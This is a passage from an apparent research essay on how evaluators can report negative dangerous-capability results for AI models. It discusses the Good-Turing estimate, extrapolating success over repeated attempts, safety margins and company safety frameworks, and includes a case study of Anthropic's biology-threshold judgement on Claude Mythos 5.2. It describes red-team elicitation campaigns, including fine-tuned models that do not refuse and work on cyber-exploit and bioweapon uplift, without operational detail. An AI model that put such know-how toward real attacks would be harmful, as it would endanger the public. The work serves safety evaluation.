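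Researchers could test a warm-up rule the same way. Evaluators who didn't know which models had a planted ability would work on each one until the rule indicated that performance had settled. The researchers would then count how often the rule indicated this before the ability appeared. None of these studies tested a stopping rule this way.

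## What a negative capability result can state without a proof of convergence

Evaluators who can't show that elicitation has converged can still report that a particular team failed, estimate the chance that the next attempt would reveal something new, extrapolate from the attempts they have made, or show that the score lies well below the level of concern. Each of these narrower claims still needs an assumption, but a weaker one than that nobody could do better.

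### Failure by a team that matches the attacker

The simplest claim covers only the conditions tested. For example, six engineers made 300 attempts on one version of a model, with named tools and 20 million tokens per attempt, and every attempt failed. If the grading is sound, this claim accurately reports what happened. To use it as evidence about risk, the evaluators must also show, using Redwood Research's comparison of labour and skills, that the attackers of concern could not outdo the six engineers.

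The evaluators therefore have to describe the attacker precisely, for example as "one person with a biology degree, $10,000 and six months" rather than just "a novice". They then know what resources their testing should match, and if they test for only two days, any reader can see the mismatch.

METR (2026) worded its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 much like this. It dated its observations to 23 September, limited them to one snapshot of the model, and said it had used the model through an API, with some extra information from Anthropic. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

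A few months earlier, METR had tried and failed to put an upper bound on the capability of an older model, Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to bound the model by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on what Anthropic had told it.

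Evaluators can also compare models. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a new model counts as acceptable if it is broadly weaker than one that developers have already judged safe. This assumes that elicitation worked equally well on both models, which identical treatment doesn't guarantee. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models gained more than older ones from larger budgets, so two models that tie at a small budget may be far apart at a large one.

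### The chance that the next attempt shows something new

If a campaign has had some successes, the evaluators can use them to estimate what they have missed. Suppose that 200 attempts to break into a test system produce 30 successes, and an evaluator sorts these by the weakness exploited. Four weaknesses come up 12, 9, 4 and 2 times, and three others come up once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt exploits a weakness nobody has seen yet is

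f₁/n = 3/200 = 1.5 per cent

where f₁ is the number of kinds of success seen exactly once and n is the number of attempts, including failures. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

The estimate comes from treating one of the 200 attempts, chosen at random, as if it had come last. That attempt would have shown something new only if no other attempt exploited the same weakness, which is true of three of the 200. This reasoning requires the real next attempt to come from the same process as the others, so the estimate cannot be used to predict what a new scaffold would find.

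Software testers use this estimate for the residual risk after fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Marcel Böhme set out the approach in *STADS* (2018). Suppose a million inputs cause no crash. With no crashes to count, the testers count the different paths that the inputs took through the code. If 40 paths came up exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 40 in a million. If every undiscovered crash lies on a path the fuzzer hasn't taken, the chance of a crash on the next input is no higher than that.

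Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and generate variations on them. This changes the distribution of inputs during the run, which makes the plain estimate unreliable. Elicitation has the same problem, because evaluators build on attempts that nearly worked.

The estimate is even less useful for a negative capability result. If no attempt has succeeded, f₁ is zero, so the estimate is zero whether there were 20 attempts or 20,000. The 3/n bound on the success rate is more useful because it shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

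The estimate can be zero in a single campaign and still be right on average. Suppose there is only one way to succeed, and it has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt. About 37 per cent of 100-attempt campaigns will see no success, and their estimate will be zero although the true chance is 1 per cent. In another 37 per cent, the success will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be 1 per cent although nothing new remains to find. These errors cancel out across campaigns, but only the campaigns with no success lead to a negative result.

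As in fuzzing, evaluators could classify failed attempts more finely, for example by strategy. If ten strategies each appeared only once in 200 failures, the chance that the next attempt tries a new one is about 5 per cent. That is higher than the 1.5 per cent from the 3/n rule, so it doesn't tighten the bound on success, but it gives some idea of whether the team was still trying new strategies when it stopped. A low figure could mean that the team had covered most of the plausible strategies, or that it kept refining its first idea, like the agents that Lim and colleagues studied.

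### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than the evaluators can. The evaluators could extrapolate their curve to that many attempts, but the result depends on how much difficulty varies between tasks.

The table compares two hypothetical sets of tasks, both with an average success rate of 11.1 per cent per attempt. In one set, every task has that success rate. The other set has five equal groups of tasks. The model succeeds on half of its attempts in the easiest group and a tenth as often in each successive group, down to once in 20,000 attempts in the hardest.

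| Attempts per task | Mixture: tasks solved at least once | Same rate for every task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
| 10 | 29.1 per cent | 69.2 per cent |
| 100 | 48.8 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 68.7 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 10,000 | 87.7 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

With a single rate, the curve levels off long before the hundredth attempt. With the mixture, it keeps rising by 18 to 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts, as successes begin to appear in one group after another. On an ordinary plot this would look like a plateau, because the hundredth attempt adds only 0.08 points, even though the next 900 attempts add another 20 points.

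Real models behave more like the mixture. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model solved 15.9 per cent of a set of software issues with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of solving any issue on each attempt, it would have solved about 97 per cent of them within 20 attempts.

Extrapolating the smooth rise is probably reasonable over a modest range, but it can't establish that the remaining tasks are impossible. Suppose the hardest fifth in the example had a success rate of exactly zero. After 100 attempts per task, the model would have solved 48.7 per cent of the tasks instead of 48.8. After 10,000, it would have solved 79.9 per cent instead of 87.7, and it would never pass 80. If the dangerous task is in the hardest group, the evaluators' data contain almost no information about it. Sigmoid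 fits to training curves have much the same problem before the curve bends.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a partial way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt in a sample, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the behaviour of interest. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and they projected this growth to much larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts held up for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

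When the target is a specific piece of text, a researcher can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. This method can therefore detect a one-in-ten-million chance without observing a success, which neither the Good-Turing estimate nor a pass rate can do. It assumes that future prompts will resemble the sample, which is reasonable for large numbers of ordinary users but less so for an attacker who spends weeks writing better prompts. The method would also be hard to apply to a long task with tools, where success can take many forms.

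### A margin below the threshold

Evaluators can also accept that their score is too low and ask whether the error could matter. They would need to show that

measured score + gain from better elicitation + progress before the next test < threshold

Suppose that concern starts at a success rate of 50 per cent and the model scores 20 per cent, which leaves a margin of 30 points. The median gap of 15.6 points that Liu and colleagues found between scaffolds would fit within that margin, but the 52-point rise that Petrov and Volkov describe would exceed it, so a margin based on typical gains protects only against errors of typical size.

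The margin must also be large enough to last until the next test. On its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports that the score on its protein-design benchmark rose from 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1 to 85.1 per cent for its successor, so a single release would have exceeded a margin of 5 points.

A margin is meaningful only if the score starts rising before the model gains the dangerous ability. A model that scores zero on a pass-or-fail task looks 50 points clear of a 50 per cent threshold, but the model that Sun and colleagues trained looked just as far from it shortly before learning to solve every puzzle. Partial-credit scores are better, although they can also level off before a jump.

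### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for testing for severe risks and responding to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, but a margin is hard to check when the threshold is defined with words like "severe".

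The best-known documents do set a standard for elicitation, and it is usually the attacker:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that seldom refuses. It treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound.
- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "alert thresholds", which should give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This is a margin measured in time.
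- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, asks for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could do. It also asks for safety margins that allow for under-elicitation.
- An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It called for new comprehensive tests once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

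None of these gives a test for when elicitation may stop. The six-month provision comes closest, but it sets a time for another search and doesn't establish that the last one was long enough. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, and that a substantially different version followed in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on regular risk reports and includes a section on external review.

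The omission makes frameworks harder to enforce. Companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which obliges them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework promises good elicitation without defining how much is enough, a regulator would struggle to prove that the developer stopped too early.

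A stopping rule based on MSER would be easy to enforce, but a developer could satisfy it by running one weak elicitation setup until the scores settled. The attacker standard is vaguer but suits the purpose better, and regulators could make it more precise by requiring developers to state the attacker's assumed budget and show that their own effort exceeded it.

### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

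In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams, and Anthropic had also applied it to Mythos 5.1. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training.

The distance to the CB-2 threshold had already become harder to judge. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models, and believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold.

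In September, Anthropic relied heavily on human judges to evaluate Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Participants also reported that the model kept producing the same design however they prompted it. A Good-Turing count of its designs would therefore be low. This is some evidence that more prompting of the same sort would add little, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning or a better scaffold would help.

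The outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found weaknesses in the support for it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red-teaming. In an automated test of RNA design, the model had one million tokens, and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times more resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the token budget or show how the score changed with it. Showing how the score changed would be a slope test. AISI's cyber results suggest that one million tokens could be far too few for a hard task, though biology may differ. The reviewers also objected that no third party had checked the judgement.

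In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the newer model for up to 16 hours on a scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in the time without it. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited literature of only shallow relevance.

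The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for Anthropic's judgement. But they only support a claim about what small teams produced in 16 hours, while the threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could work for months. The teams also reported serious problems with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. Under the proposal, some of this work may count as warm-up, and the feasibility scores could be higher with working tools.

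Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but asked how high the feasibility score would have had to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise. Anthropic publishes cutoffs for some tests of the lower threshold. For example, it considers a score above 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Without a cutoff for the feasibility score, nobody outside the company can tell whether 3 out of 10 leaves a wide or narrow margin.

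Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and doubts that "this methodology will catch that day in advance". The evidence from fine-tuning supports this doubt. If poor judgement is the remaining obstacle, a scaffold that supplied better judgement could remove that obstacle between one release and the next, and earlier modest gains in scores would give little warning.

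Anthropic doesn't rely on the negative result alone. It had already extended its restrictions on dual-use biology to Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that model to be below CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the underlying model as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers must apply for access to the same model as Mythos. Starting safeguards below the threshold leaves a margin that reduces the harm from a misjudged test result. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this margin explicit, with warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 tied to the particular bottlenecks a model has reduced.

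### Whether anyone can bound a current model from above

A sceptic could reply that the maximum capability of every current model is unknown. Suppose someone claims that today's best model could do nearly all AI research if a strong team spent four years on elicitation, using a tenth of the compute originally used to train it. Many specialists would doubt this claim, but they have no practical way to disprove it.

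Developers replace their leading models every few months, so nobody spends years finding out what one of them can do. Thousands of researchers did spend years working with some older models, such as BERT, a language model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. New techniques can also matter a great deal. The public first saw models trained to reason at length in late 2024, and other methods of similar importance may not have been found yet.

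This is a sound objection to any claim about a ceiling, even when the scores have settled. The best reply is that most safety decisions depend on what certain people could do with the model before a certain date, so they don't need a ceiling. A lone attacker doesn't have a strong team and four years, and if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it when someone publishes a better method. The conditional claim is still defensible if it specifies the attacker and an expiry date.

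Comparing results with past trends also helps. METR could not use its tasks to set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capability, but the results were roughly in line with earlier progress. This makes a huge hidden ability less likely without ruling one out, and it offers little protection against a sudden jump in capability.

The reply is much weaker for a model with published weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw it. The sceptic's team, with four years to work, is then a realistic attacker, so a negative result from a few weeks of testing shouldn't count for much.

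### A reporting template

A report could give the following information, shown here for an invented cybersecurity test with bounds at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No working exploit in 300 attempts, August to October 2026 |
| Model | One named snapshot, trained not to refuse |
| Attacker | One skilled person with three months and $20,000 |
| Team and methods | Six engineers for three months; four scaffolds and one round of fine-tuning, with a log of every change |
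| Final setup | Fixed before the 300 counted attempts; 20 million tokens each |
| Bound for this setup | At most 1 per cent per attempt, or 9.5 per cent for an attacker who makes ten attempts |
| Effect of budget | No attempt completed another step after 10 million tokens; up to 1 per cent of attempts might do so |
| Continuation test | A second team made 100 more attempts with its own methods; the report fixed in advance what gain would count against the claim |
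| Planted abilities | The same methods recovered 9 of 10; the true recovery rate could be as low as 55 per cent |
| Margin | Best attempt completed 4 of 12 steps; concern starts at 9 |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or earlier if a better public scaffold appears or the weights leave the developer's servers |
| Outside check | Who saw the full data, and who could edit the report |
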